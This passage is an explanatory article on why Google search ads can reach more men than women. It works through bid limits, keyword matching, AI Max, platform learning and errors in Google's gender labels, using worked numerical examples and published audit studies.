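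An advertiser without such records could vary its bid at random while keeping everything else the same. If women cost more, raising the bid until it wins nearly every auction should bring the male share close to the share of men among eligible searches. Price could not explain any skew that remained.

There is even less evidence for Google Search. Corpus and Koenecke name competition as one of three main causes of skewed delivery. The state agency later paid more per thousand impressions for women than for men in single-gender campaigns, but Corpus and Koenecke could not establish why its original campaign had skewed towards men.

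### How a bid ceiling can worsen the skew

Tucker told Scientific American that spending more would show the ad to more women but leave the proportion of women unchanged. Ali and colleagues' budget experiment suggests that the proportion does change with budget. Either can be true, depending on how many cheap auctions there are for each gender.

In the first example, prices started at zero for both men and women. Raising the bid from $2 to $3 per click would increase the number of auctions won by the same proportion for each gender, so the male share would stay at 0.545. The male share would fall only with bids above $4, when the advertiser was already winning every auction for men.

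Now suppose prices run from $0.04 to $0.20 for men and from $0.06 to $0.24 for women, so the lowest price is higher for women. The number of searches and the click-through rate stay the same.

| Bid per impression | Bid per click | Men's auctions won | Women's auctions won | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.24 | $4.80 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |
| $0.16 | $3.20 | 75% | 55.6% | 0.574 |
| $0.10 | $2.00 | 37.5% | 22.2% | 0.628 |
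| $0.07 | $1.40 | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.771 |

Cutting the bid from $0.16 to $0.10 halves the ad's impressions among men and reduces those among women by 60 per cent. Men's share of impressions rises from 0.574 to 0.628, even though rivals' bids stay the same. At $0.06 or below, the ad would reach no women.

The STEM website may have been in a similar position. Its initial limit of $0.20 per click was less than half of Facebook's average suggested bid and close to the average low end of the suggested range, $0.19. A low bid might have turned a modest price difference into a larger skew. Men also saw more of the ad in the 29 countries where the website raised its bid, but ads were more expensive there, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the higher bid.

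A target CPA can cap bids even though it applies only to the average cost per conversion. Suppose 10 per cent of clicks convert for both genders in the example, and the advertiser pays the price it had to beat. Conversions then cost about $21 each on average with a bid of $0.16 per impression, and about $15 with a bid of $0.10. An advertiser who lowered the target from $21 to $15 to save money would therefore raise the male share from 0.574 to 0.628 without changing any gender setting.

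Google's August 2026 change could have the opposite effect, because it lets some campaigns with tight budgets pay more per conversion. If women cost more to reach, the higher bids would bring in more of them. An advertiser who lowered the target to keep the old cost per conversion would probably also keep the old skew.

Advertisers can also set a maximum bid with target CPA, but only through a portfolio strategy, which can cover several campaigns. The limit applies only in Search Network auctions, and Google advises against setting one because it restricts the bidding software. An advertiser who sets one anyway should check the male share before and after changing the limit.

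### The $2 cap on nonprofit grants

Google's Ad Grants programme gives nonprofits up to about $10,000 a month of free search advertising. Descriptions of it often mention a maximum bid of $2 per click. In the example above, a $2 bid produces a male share of 0.628, so a nonprofit that would otherwise bid $3.20 could end up with a noticeably more male audience.

However, the cap no longer applies to most newer accounts. Google lifted it for campaigns that maximise conversions around the time that wider policy changes took effect in January 2018, as Search Engine Land's *Google Ad Grants policy changes include 5% CTR minimum* reported. Under Google's *Programme overview*, from June 2026, the $2 limit still covers manual bidding, but maximise conversions, target CPA and target ROAS can exceed it. Other Smart Bidding strategies remain capped, including, on a literal reading, maximise conversion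 value.

Google's *Account management policy* generally requires accounts created since 22 April 2019 to use one of those four conversion-based strategies. The cap therefore matters mainly for older accounts that still bid manually, and perhaps for nonprofits using maximise conversion value. Google's *Understanding Budgets and Bidding* also allows a nonprofit without conversion data to start with maximise clicks. The terms do not name that strategy when they describe the cap, so a nonprofit using it would need to check the bids in its own account.

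Google says in *Expectations of the program* that the manual limit is meant to prevent auction inflation so that nonprofits can get more clicks from their grants. The limit may well do that, but the extra clicks would come from the cheaper auctions, and if those were mostly to show ads to men, the audience would become more male.

Even without the cap, a nonprofit can restrict its own bids by setting a very low target CPA, which Google lists among the possible reasons for an unspent grant. Grant ads also appear below those of paying advertisers, whatever the nonprofit bids. If paying advertisers competed harder for women and filled the available places more often, the grant ad would reach fewer women, and a higher bid might not help much.

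## How keywords, searchers and early learning change the audience

Before an ad can compete in an auction, somebody has to make a search and Google has to match it to the ad. Either step can favour one gender, whatever happens in the bidding. If each auction won counts as one impression, the ratio of men's impressions to women's is the product of three ratios:

(men's searches ÷ women's searches) × (share of men's searches matched ÷ share of women's searches matched) × (share of men's auctions won ÷ share of women's auctions won)

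"Searches" here means every search on the subject, such as everything people in a state type about starting a business. Each invented campaign below has one ratio of 1.2 and two ratios of 1.

| | More men search | Google matches more of men's searches | The ad wins more of men's auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, men / women | 12,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| Searches matched | 50% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
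| Auctions won | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 50% |
| Impressions | 3,000 / 2,500 | 3,000 / 2,500 | 3,000 / 2,500 |
| Male share | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

The product is 1.2 × 1 × 1 for the first campaign and 1 × 1 × 1.2 for the last, so a report of impressions by gender looks the same for both. But a woman's search is less likely than a man's to bring up the ad in the last campaign, and equally likely in the first.

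Small differences can also multiply into a larger one. The state agency's maximise clicks campaign had about 1.23 impressions to men for each one to women, and three male-to-female ratios of 1.07, multiplied together, would be enough to produce that. Ratios can also cancel out. If men made 20 per cent more searches than women, but the ad won 50 per cent of the auctions for men's searches and 60 per cent for women's, half the impressions would go to men.

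The formula does help compare the agency's two campaigns. They used the same keywords and locations over the same months, but the second had only 0.94 impressions to men for each one to women. If both campaigns drew on the same searches, the first two ratios were the same for each, and the third was about 1.3 times as high under maximise clicks, so the difference would have come from the auctions. But the campaigns may have divided the searches unevenly, because Google enters only one bid per auction when an advertiser has several similar keywords. The comparison also cannot show which campaign was closer to the gender mix of the people searching.

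### What Google reports by gender

Google reports impressions, clicks, conversions and cost by gender, but it does not appear to publish the gender mix of the people who search for a keyword or of those whose searches it matches to an ad.

Impression share is the closest measure to the third ratio. Google's *About impression share* defines it as the impressions an ad received divided by the estimated number it was eligible to receive. In the first campaign in the table, impression share would be 50 per cent for both genders, which implies 6,000 eligible searches by men and 5,000 by women. In the last campaign, it would be 60 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women, which implies 5,000 eligible searches by each. An advertiser with these figures could tell the two campaigns apart.

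It is unclear whether advertisers can get impression share by gender. Google says impression share is available for campaigns, ad groups (sets of keywords and ads within a campaign), product groups and keywords, and does not mention gender. A forum user, LP AI (2024), in *Search Impression Share and Gender*, reported seeing it by gender in the Google Ads interface. Google's support team replied that its API, which lets software retrieve the data, did not yet offer this. Google's *gender_view*, which documents reporting for its Search Ads 360 tool, lists impression share as a possible field but warns that some of the listed fields do not work in the gender report. An advertiser would have to check its own account. It could also run a separate campaign for each gender and compare their impression shares, although splitting the campaign might change the bids.

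Impression share is also incomplete, because Google counts only auctions in which the ad was reasonably competitive. It might leave out an auction where the bid would have to rise by 1,000 per cent for the ad to appear. If rivals bid that much for some women's searches, those searches would be missing from the total, and women's impression share would be overstated. The figure also excludes search partners, which are other companies' sites that carry Google's search ads.

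According to Google's *GenderView*, statistics by gender are totals for each ad group, so an advertiser who wants to know the gender mix for a particular set of keywords can put those keywords in a separate ad group.

### Who searches, and in what words

Estimates of the gender mix of Google's users differ. Corpus and Koenecke cite the browsing-data company SimilarWeb, which put it at 58 per cent male in November 2025. They also cite a Swiss survey that found no significant difference between men's and women's use. If 58 per cent were right for the agency's keywords, men would make 1.38 searches for each one by women, and the ad could have reached an audience 55 per cent male while winning a larger share of women's auctions than of men's. But neither estimate is specific to people looking up business grants in one American state, and the gender mix for a single query can differ greatly from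 that of the whole site.

Some evidence suggests that men and women also phrase their searches differently. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2018) found that women's queries on Bing were longer than men's. Women also made 50 per cent more "experiential" queries, such as those about the searcher's own cancer, than their share of all searches would predict. Experiential queries averaged 13.2 words.

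The same study found that, across 18 cancers, the known gender mix for each disease explained only about a third of the variation in the gender mix of people making such queries about it. Advertisers therefore cannot assume that people who search about a need have the same gender mix as people who have it.

Other differences between women and men are small. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), 28 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men made navigational queries, which are searches for a particular website. Slightly more men than women made rare queries, and about 17 per cent of each gender made very common ones. Age mattered much more, with 30 per cent of older users making navigational queries compared with 13 per cent of younger ones.

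People sometimes include gender in their search queries. *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation* (2023) collected about 4.7 million cases from search logs in which someone repeated a search with a gender term added, such as "leadership quotes" followed by "leadership quotes by women". The added term describes what the person wants to find, which is only a clue to who is searching. A man may well want leadership quotes by women, though "bmi calculator for men" probably comes mostly from men.

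The wording of a search can affect whether an ad wins the auction, as well as whether the search matches a keyword. Suppose an ad wins 60 per cent of auctions on "business grants" and 40 per cent on "how to fund a new business", for men and women alike. Men make 6,000 searches with the first phrase and 4,000 with the second, while women make 4,000 with the first and 6,000 with the second. The ad wins 5,200 of men's auctions and 4,800 of women's, a male share of 0.52, because women more often use the phrase on which it wins less often. An advertiser who looked only at the campaign's totals might wrongly conclude that the bidding favoured men.

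### How matching changes the audience

The match type determines how much differences in wording between men's and women's queries skew the audience. Long, specific queries are more likely to fall outside an exact match keyword. If women's queries on a subject are longer, exact match might pick up 50 per cent of men's searches and 40 per cent of women's. That alone would give a male share of 0.556. A looser match type that caught 90 per cent of both would remove the gap, but it would also bring in searches on related subjects, each with its own gender mix.

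Broad match, the default, can show an ad on searches that do not contain the keyword's direct meaning. Google says broad match may also consider the content of the advertiser's web pages, the other keywords in the ad group and the person's recent searches. The ad may therefore match one person's search but not another's, even if both type the same words. If men and women tend to have different recent searches, the second ratio could differ from 1 even for a single query, but nothing Google has published shows whether this happens.

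AI Max widens matching further. Its "search term matching" feature combines broad match with keywordless matching, which uses the text of the advertiser's ads and web pages to find searches, according to Google's *Optimize Google Ads with AI Max for Search campaigns*. If an agency's website covers tax as well as grants, its ads could appear for searches about sales tax even if none of its keywords mention it.

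Suppose a campaign gets 5,000 impressions from its original keywords, half of them to men, and AI Max adds 2,500 impressions that are 65 per cent male. The campaign's male share rises from 50 to 55 per cent, although people using the original queries see the ads just as before.

AI Max can also use generative AI to adapt the ad's wording to the search, and send people to whichever page of the website Google predicts will perform best. If the new wording or page appeals more to one gender, it could change click-through and conversion rates, and therefore the share of auctions the ad wins.

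Google will have switched some advertisers to AI Max without their choosing it. Ervin (2026), in *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max*, announced that the automatic switch in September would include campaigns using either the campaign-wide broad match setting or "automatically created assets", an older feature that writes ad text. Google postponed the change until February 2027 for Dynamic Search Ads, which use a website's content instead of keywords.

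Google said the new settings would mirror the old ones, but campaigns that had used automatic ad text would have search term matching turned on by default. This could show ads from an advertiser with narrow keywords on a much wider range of searches. Advertisers could avoid the automatic upgrade by turning off the older features first, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto-upgrade on September 1*. If a campaign's male share changed in the autumn of 2026, it is worth checking whether the upgrade turned on search term matching.

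Google's search terms report labels the additional searches "AI Max" and shows whether each came from broad match or keywordless matching. Advertisers can also switch AI Max off for a single ad group. Since Google reports gender by ad group, they could compare the male share with AI Max on and off.

Negative keywords stop an ad from appearing on searches that contain a given term. They can remove more of one gender's searches than the advertiser intended. An agency promoting business grants might exclude "childcare" to avoid parents who want help with nursery fees, but it would also lose people who want to open a nursery, many of whom may be women.

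### Places, times, devices and seasons

Limiting a campaign to one state probably has little effect on its gender mix. But the agency also paired many of its keywords with the state's name, and people who type their state's name may differ from those who just type "business grants".

Time of day can affect two of the ratios in the formula. If an advertiser schedules ads to stop at 6 p.m., all evening searches become ineligible, which affects the second ratio. If the budget runs out at 6 p.m. instead, the ad is eligible but does not appear, which affects the third. Google's impression share figures separate losses due to budget from losses due to a low Ad Rank, so advertisers can at least see how often their budget ran out.

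Device settings can also change the audience. Excluding phones would remove all phone searches, while bidding less on them would lose only some of the auctions. Google lets advertisers set a different target CPA for phones, computers and tablets. If women made a larger share of their searches on phones than men did, a lower phone target would raise the male share of the audience, even if the advertiser had lowered it only because phone users bought less.

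The audience's gender mix can change with the season even if the advertiser changes nothing. For example, more men may search for flower delivery just before Valentine's Day, which would raise the male share of a florist's audience for two weeks. This complicates before-and-after comparisons. The state agency's original campaigns ran from April to November 2024, and its attempt to correct the skew ran in January and February 2025, when New Year plans and the approaching tax deadline may have brought different people to the same keywords.

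Search partner sites have their own audiences. A shopping site used mainly by women would supply mostly women's searches, and Google's software can raise or lower bids depending on the partner site. The Search Ads 360 gender report can separate results by network, which would show whether partner sites account for a skew.

The best evidence that the choice of site matters comes from display advertising. *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (Wu, 2025) reports 61 experiments on Google's Display Network. Ads shown across the whole network, the default, consistently reached an audience that was 63 per cent male, compared with 50 per cent for ads shown only on YouTube's website. Changing the gender implied by the ad's image had no consistent effect, in contrast to Ali and colleagues' results on Facebook.

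Wu notes that an advertiser may not know about the skew in the default setting, or may lack the tools and budget to find more balanced sites. Some of the difference between 63 and 50 per cent could reflect who visits those sites. The figures do not apply to search, but they are a good reason to check partner sites before rewriting an ad.

### While the platform is still learning

The audience can also change as Google learns how good an ad is. The main evidence concerns race and religion, so applying it to gender is an inference. *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2024) followed up on Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google searches for names typical of Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads for criminal record checks.

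They combined 62 first names with 14 common surnames and dropped three combinations that belonged to well-known people. They set up a separate Google search campaign for each of the remaining 865 names, all with the same ad for federal government jobs and a maximum bid of $10 per click. The campaigns ran for six weeks in 2019.

| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly searches per name | 13,011 | 4,618 |
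| Average impressions per campaign | 88 | 13 |
| Campaigns with no impressions | 16 | 108 |
| Google had reported a quality score | 95% | 74% |
| Average click-through rate | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| Final status: eligible to appear | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Final status: low quality score | 53.7% | 38.6% |
| Final status: bid too low | 35.2% | 39.0% |

Few people who search for a person's name want a government job, and whenever Google scored the job ad, it gave a low score, most often the lowest possible. White names are more common, so Google gathered data on them sooner and dropped more of the campaigns that targeted them. By the end, the ad was twice as likely to be eligible to appear in a search for a Black name as in a search for a white one.

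Search volume accounted for much of the gap. Black-name campaigns were 11.1 percentage points more likely to be eligible, but adjusting for past impressions and how often people searched for each name reduced the difference to 4.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The difference was also not significant among names with about 550 searches a month, where Black-name campaigns were 3.3 points more likely to be eligible, or among names with about 5,500, where white-name campaigns were 5.7 points more likely to be.

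Price mattered too. Google's estimate of the bid needed for the first page averaged $12.15 for white names and $11.21 for Black names. Adjusting for this reduced the gap from 10.3 points to 6.5. On these figures, willingness to pay explains more than a third of the gap, though Lambrecht and Tucker say it explains only a small part.

The evidence for learning is also less direct than the headline result suggests. The published percentages imply that about 35 of the 96 eligible Black-name campaigns had never appeared, compared with one of the 48 eligible white-name campaigns. Lambrecht and Tucker include the campaigns that never appeared because their ads could have appeared if somebody had searched. Without those campaigns, the gap is 7.5 points. Search volume still helps explain the gap, but whether Google had reported a quality score does not, probably because nearly all the remaining campaigns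 had one.

The ad may also have survived on some Black names partly because it had a higher click-through rate there. Dividing all clicks by all impressions gives 1.1 per cent for Black names and 0.7 per cent for white names. The rates in the table instead give equal weight to every campaign with impressions, which Lambrecht and Tucker prefer because Google judges each campaign separately.

### Why a small group sees more of a poor ad

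Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate the problem with an advertiser that targets one group of 300 Black people and another of 3,000 white people. The platform needs 100 observations from each group to learn that the ad is poor, so 100 people in each group see it. That is 33 per cent of the smaller group but only 3 per cent of the larger one. They argue that fairness depends on the percentage, because it is the chance that any one person sees the ad.

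If the groups were 300 women and 3,000 men, each making one search, men would receive exactly half the impressions. In the formula, the male-to-female ratio is 10 for searches and 0.1 for the rate of winning auctions, so the two cancel out. An advertiser aiming for parity would see an equal split, even though each woman would be ten times as likely as each man to see the ad.

A second study by Lambrecht and Tucker shows that a useful ad can lose eligibility early. They used broad match to advertise a government website on employment law to people searching for "discrimination" together with one of 12 religious terms. After one day, Google had given the ad a low quality score on the "Muslim" keyword, with 20 impressions and no clicks, and on the "Jewish" keyword, with 18 impressions and one click. Google stopped treating both campaigns as eligible.

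Nine other campaigns had at most two impressions each, and eight of them were still eligible. The campaign for "Christian", with two clicks from 25 impressions, was also still eligible. The ad had therefore disappeared from two of the three most active searches, where people may have needed it most. These numbers are tiny, and one more click could have changed the result, but they suggest that Google can start to reject an ad after about 20 impressions.

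Any effect on gender would depend on men and women using different keywords, because each of these campaigns covered a single keyword. Suppose only men use one keyword, making 100 searches a day, and only women use another, making 10. The ad appears on every search until it reaches 100 impressions for a keyword, and Google then drops it from that keyword. The male share of impressions is 0.91 on the first day. Only women see the ad from the second day to the tenth, and the male share over all ten days is 0.5. An advertiser could therefore report a strong skew towards men, a complete skew towards women or parity, depending on which days it counted.

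An ad that Google judged to be good would stay on both keywords, so this swing would not occur. Bids can still change while the software learns. Corpus and Koenecke warn that results are likely to be unstable during this "cold start" period. Its length varies between campaigns, and they advise estimating it from past data and running any test for longer than that.

Google recommends judging Smart Bidding over a period with at least 30 conversions, such as a month or longer. With the agency's budget of $65 a day and target of $2.50 per conversion, a campaign could get 30 conversions in less than two days. Its rarest keywords may have had only a few impressions by then, so the male share on them may still change long after the campaign's overall share has settled.

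## How Google assigns gender and what "unknown" does to the count

Advertisers cannot see who is searching, so they count men and women by Google's labels. Someone with the wrong label counts towards the wrong gender, and someone with no label is left out of the male share calculation. Either problem can hide a real skew or create a false one.

### Where the labels come from

Google may take a signed-in user's gender from their account settings, according to Google's *About demographic targeting*. Users can change it in My Ads Center, where they manage the ads they see. Google may also receive details that people have shared on other sites, such as social networks.

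Google sometimes estimates gender from online activity. Google gives the example of Sarah, who visits gardening sites whose readers are mostly women. When she is signed out, Google could add her browser to its "female" category. A man who read the same sites could also be labeled female, and so could anyone who borrowed Sarah's computer.

The gardening sites would matter less when Sarah uses Google Search, because Google relies mainly on activity on its own services, such as YouTube, for ads on its own sites. It relies mainly on activity on other companies' sites and apps for ads elsewhere. The same person could therefore have a gender label in a display campaign and none in a search campaign.

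Everybody else is "unknown". Google's account settings let people give their gender as "male", "female", "rather not say" or a custom answer. A Google spokesperson confirmed that people who choose "rather not say" or enter a custom answer also count as unknown, according to The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021).

### How often the labels are right

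In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) compared Google's labels with people's own answers. In October 2014 they surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who stated their gender and pasted in a copy of the page where Google showed what it had inferred about them. The page gave one label for Google's own services and another for ads across the web. The first is probably closer to what a search campaign uses.

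The analysis covered 481 people, of whom 397 were signed in. Among the signed-in people, 66 per cent had the right gender label for Google's services, 5 per cent had the wrong one and 29 per cent had none. None of the 84 signed-out people had a label for Google's services, though about a quarter of them had one for ads across the web.

A newer study, *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023), found higher accuracy. For a week in late 2022, 158 Americans used a browser extension that copied their Google Ads Settings after every fifth page they visited. Google had a gender label for 97 per cent of them. The label was right for 145 of the 152 people in the comparison. Two participants were left out because their label switched between male and female during the week.

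However, all the participants were signed in with personalised ads turned on, and the study excluded anyone who had visited fewer than 100 pages. Many of the correct labels may have come from the gender people had entered in their accounts, so the result is weak evidence of how well Google estimates gender from activity.

| Labels tested | Date | Share of labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Google's services, signed in | 2014 | 93% |
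| Google's ads across the web, signed in | 2014 | 90% |
| Google's ads across the web, signed out | 2014 | 82% |
| Google Ads Settings, signed in | 2022 | 95% |
| "Male" labels from 14 data brokers | Published 2019 | 42% on average |

The last row comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which compared the consumer profiles that data brokers compile and sell with survey panel members' answers. Accuracy ranged from 25.7 per cent for the worst broker to 62.7 per cent for the best. It averaged 37.2 per cent in households with children and 51.4 per cent in those without, perhaps because families share devices.

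Neumann and colleagues compare these results with the 50 per cent that random guessing would achieve if half the panel were men. If the panel had more women than men, random guessing would score lower, and the brokers' results would look better by comparison. The figures don't apply to Google, which can use account settings. But they suggest that an advertiser who bought a broker's data to fill in the unknown column might do little better than guess.

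Shared devices can also be a problem for Google, because a label describes an account or a browser rather than the person using it. In the 2014 survey, 54 per cent of the 28 signed-in people who shared an account had the right label for Google's services. Tschantz and colleagues also caution that the labels Google showed users may not have been the ones it used for advertising.

### What wrong labels do to the male share

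Suppose an ad gets 6,000 impressions from men and 4,000 from women. Google assigns a gender to everyone, but mislabels 10 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women.

| | Labelled male | Labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,400 | 600 |
| Women | 400 | 3,600 |
| Total | 5,800 | 4,200 |

The true male share is 0.60, but the campaign report shows 0.58. When Google mislabels men and women at the same rate, the reported share moves towards 0.5, because more people in the larger group are mislabelled than in the smaller one. If Google mislabelled 25 per cent of each gender, the report would show 0.55.

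An advertiser who knows the error rates can reverse the effect:

true male share = (reported male share − share of women labelled male) ÷ (1 − share of men labelled female − share of women labelled male)

In the example, this is (0.58 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 0.60.

Unequal error rates can make an evenly split audience look skewed. Figures from Tschantz and colleagues imply that among signed-in people with a gender label for Google's services, about 12 per cent of women were labelled male and about 3 per cent of men were labelled female. At those rates, a campaign that reached men and women equally would show a male share of 0.545, almost as high as the 0.55 in the state agency's maximise clicks campaign. Correcting for the errors would lower the agency's figure to 0.51.

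But the 12 per cent represents only 13 or 14 women, and the survey was done in 2014, ten years before the agency's campaign ended. In the 2022 test, the labels were wrong for 2 of 92 women and 1 of 56 men, or about 2 per cent of each. Correcting for those errors would leave the agency's figure at 0.55. Mislabelling could explain nearly all of the skew or none of it, depending on which test is the better guide. Neither sample was chosen to resemble people looking up business grants.

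The correction also requires the right error rate, which is the share of men who were given the wrong label. The data broker study instead reports the share of "male" labels that belonged to men, and that figure changes with the audience. In the example, Google mislabels 10 per cent of each gender, but 93 per cent of male labels and 86 per cent of female labels are correct. In an evenly split population, both figures would be 90 per cent. An advertiser who applied that 90 per cent to this campaign would estimate a male share of 0.564, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.58.

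### When the label affects who sees the ad

The formula assumes that delivery depends on people's behavior, and that the gender label only affects how Google counts them afterwards. If the bidding software uses the label to set bids, the error is in the opposite direction.

Suppose men and women each make 10,000 searches, and Google again mislabels 10 per cent of each gender. In the first column below, the ad wins 60 per cent of men's auctions and 40 per cent of women's. In the second, it wins 60 per cent of auctions for people labelled male and 40 per cent for people labelled female, whatever their actual gender.

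| | Delivery follows actual gender | Delivery follows the label |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions to men | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Impressions to women | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| True male share | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Reported male share | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Share after the correction | 0.60 | 0.625 |

When delivery follows the gender label, the report overstates the skew, and the correction makes the error worse. Google treats 1,000 mislabelled women as men when it delivers the ad, and all of them would see it if the ad won every auction. Reaching these women reduces the true skew but not the reported one, because the report counts them as men.

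Google does not disclose whether its bidding software uses gender labels, so an advertiser cannot be sure which column applies. Signals such as device or past searches might follow actual gender more closely than the label does, and a real campaign could fall between the two columns.

The second column certainly applies when the advertiser itself targets by gender. A campaign aimed only at women reaches people Google has labelled female, so its report will show a male share of zero even if one in ten of them is a man.

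### Wrong labels when comparing two ads

Comparing two ads removes some of these problems. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines audits in which a researcher runs two ads at the same time to the same audience. One ad is for something the researcher expects the platform to steer towards a particular group, and the other is neutral. Who is online affects both ads equally, so a difference in delivery between them points to the platform's algorithm.

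The researcher needs to know who is in the audience. Some US states publish voter records that include race, but elsewhere the researcher may have to infer race, which introduces errors. Imana and colleagues prove that if the platform treats both ads alike, these errors do not create a difference between the ads. If there is a real difference, the errors make it look smaller.

The same reasoning works for gender. Suppose an audience has 10,000 people labelled male and 10,000 labelled female, with 10 per cent of each group mislabelled. The neutral ad reaches 10 per cent of everyone, and the other ad reaches 12 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women. Women actually make up 40 per cent of the second ad's audience, 10 percentage points less than their share of the neutral ad's audience. Going by the labels, they make up 42 per cent, so the gap appears to be 8 points.

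With a small sample, that loss can determine whether the gap is statistically significant. If each ad reached only 170 people, a 10-point gap would just pass the one-sided test that Imana and colleagues use, but an 8-point gap would not.

Their correction uses the platform's totals and the known error rates of the labels to work out how widely the platform showed the ads and how strongly it favoured one group. From these, it estimates how many people in each group actually saw each ad. It needs no information about individual viewers, which platforms do not provide.

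They tested the method on race, using simulated ads and a common technique for guessing race from surname and address. In a sample of North Carolina voters, 47 per cent of the people it classed as Black were white, and 14 per cent of those it classed as white were Black. With a target audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 saw each ad, a researcher who ignored these errors would miss a skew if the ad reached Black people at a rate between 8 and 26 per cent below normal. With the correction, they detected the skew throughout that range. Larger audiences also narrowed the range in which the errors hid a skew.

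Those results probably make the correction look better than it is. The correction enlarges chance variation as well as real skew, so a significance test that treats the corrected numbers as ordinary counts will find skew too often. Imana and colleagues use only the expected error rates and leave the uncertainty around them to future work.

They also assume that the platform responds to people's actual race, not to the researcher's guess. That is reasonable there because the platform doesn't use those guesses to deliver the ad. The assumption is less safe on Google Search, where Google both assigns the gender labels and delivers the ads.

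The same logic helps to interpret the state agency's two campaigns, although they were not a formal test of this kind. Their male shares were 0.55 and 0.486, a gap of about 0.064. If Google mislabelled people at the same rates in both campaigns and delivery followed actual gender, the true gap was about 0.075 using the 2014 error rates, or 0.067 using the 2022 ones. If delivery followed the labels, the true gap was smaller than 0.064 but still above zero. Mislabelling might explain why one campaign appeared to favour men, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between the two.

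### How many people have no label, and who they are

Many people have no gender label because they can search without signing in. In the 2014 survey, 42 per cent of all participants, signed in or not, had no gender label for Google's services.

Advertisers often quote a similar figure of 40 per cent, which comes from Practical Ecommerce's *Using Demographic Targeting in AdWords*. In the single client account it describes, about 40 per cent of searchers were of unknown age and gender. A Google representative told the author that about 50 per cent was typical. Both figures are anecdotal and date from when Google Ads was still called AdWords.

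PPC Hero's *How Often Does Google Search Match to Demographics?* examined 80 large accounts and found that the share of impressions with a gender label had risen moderately over a year. If that rise continued, 40 per cent may now be too high for the unknown share. Privacy controls could have increased the unknown share again, since Google says its iPhone apps do not use activity on other companies' sites and apps to estimate demographics unless the user has consented.

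Corpus and Koenecke do not report how many of the agency's impressions were unlabelled, but advertisers can find the number of unknown impressions for their own campaigns in Google's gender report.

It is harder to find out who those people are. Corpus and Koenecke argue that they are more likely than others to be non-binary, or to have a low income and little online activity. There is some direct evidence about non-binary people, since Google has confirmed that it counts a custom gender as unknown, but not every non-binary person has entered one. All four non-binary people in the comparison by Reitinger and colleagues were labeled incorrectly.

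Most users in Google's "unknown" category are probably men or women. If 40 per cent of searchers were unknown and 2 per cent were non-binary, non-binary people would make up only one in twenty of the unknown group, even if Google labelled none of them male or female.

The evidence about income comes from data brokers. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues ran five field tests with 15 brokers and found that better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. They link this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski found that one broker had no match or the wrong age for about half of Hispanic voters in North Carolina, compared with about a third of white voters.

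These findings make it plausible that Google has less information about poorer people, but they don't establish it, because a poor person with one Android phone may be signed in to Google all day.

Other people have no label because they avoid tracking, and they may be well off and constantly online. Among signed-out people in the 2014 survey, 21 per cent had a correct gender label for ads across the web, compared with 7 per cent of those who used AdBlock. The difference did not hold up when Tschantz and colleagues checked it in a second part of their data. If people who avoid tracking are mostly men and people with little online activity are mostly women, the unknown group could lean either way.

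A difference in labelling rates can create a skew in the report even when the audience is balanced. Suppose an ad gets 10,000 impressions from men and 10,000 from women, and Google labels 80 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women. The report will show 8,000 male impressions and 7,000 female ones, a male share of 0.533. The 2014 survey showed no sign of such a gap, as about 70 per cent of both signed-in men and signed-in women had a label for Google's services. But if Google started to label a larger share of men, or a smaller share of women, a campaign's reported male share would rise even if its audience stayed the same.

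### How far the unknown group could move the result

Suppose a campaign has 5,500 impressions from people labelled male, 4,500 from people labelled female and 4,000 from unknown users. For simplicity, assume the labels are correct and everyone in the unknown group is a man or a woman. Men account for 55% of the labelled impressions.

Men would account for 5,500 of 14,000 impressions (0.393) if every unknown user were a woman, and 9,500 (0.679) if every unknown user were a man. Without further information, the true male share could be anywhere between those figures. The range is as wide as the unknown group's share of impressions, here 29 per cent, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

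The extremes are unlikely, so it is often more useful to calculate what share of the unknown impressions would have to come from men for the skew to disappear. Parity would require 7,000 impressions from men, so men would have to account for 1,500 of the 4,000 unknown impressions, or 37.5 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for unknown groups of different sizes, keeping the male share among labelled users at 0.55.

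| Unknown share of impressions | Lowest possible male share | Highest possible male share | Male share of unknown group that would give parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.495 | 0.595 | 5% |
| 29% | 0.393 | 0.679 | 37.5% |
| 40% | 0.330 | 0.730 | 42.5% |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.775 | 45% |

If 10 per cent of the audience is unknown, almost all of the unlabelled people would have to be women to erase the skew, so the finding is fairly reliable. If 50 per cent is unknown, the skew would disappear if the unlabelled people were 45 per cent male. An advertiser could hardly rule that out, since they would be no more skewed than the labelled audience.

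Outside information can narrow the range. If the advertiser in the original example had good reason to think the unknown group was between 40 and 60 per cent male, the overall male share would be between 0.507 and 0.564. A survey of the advertiser's website visitors could provide some evidence, but it would cover only people who had clicked, and men and women may click at different rates.

### What the simulations add

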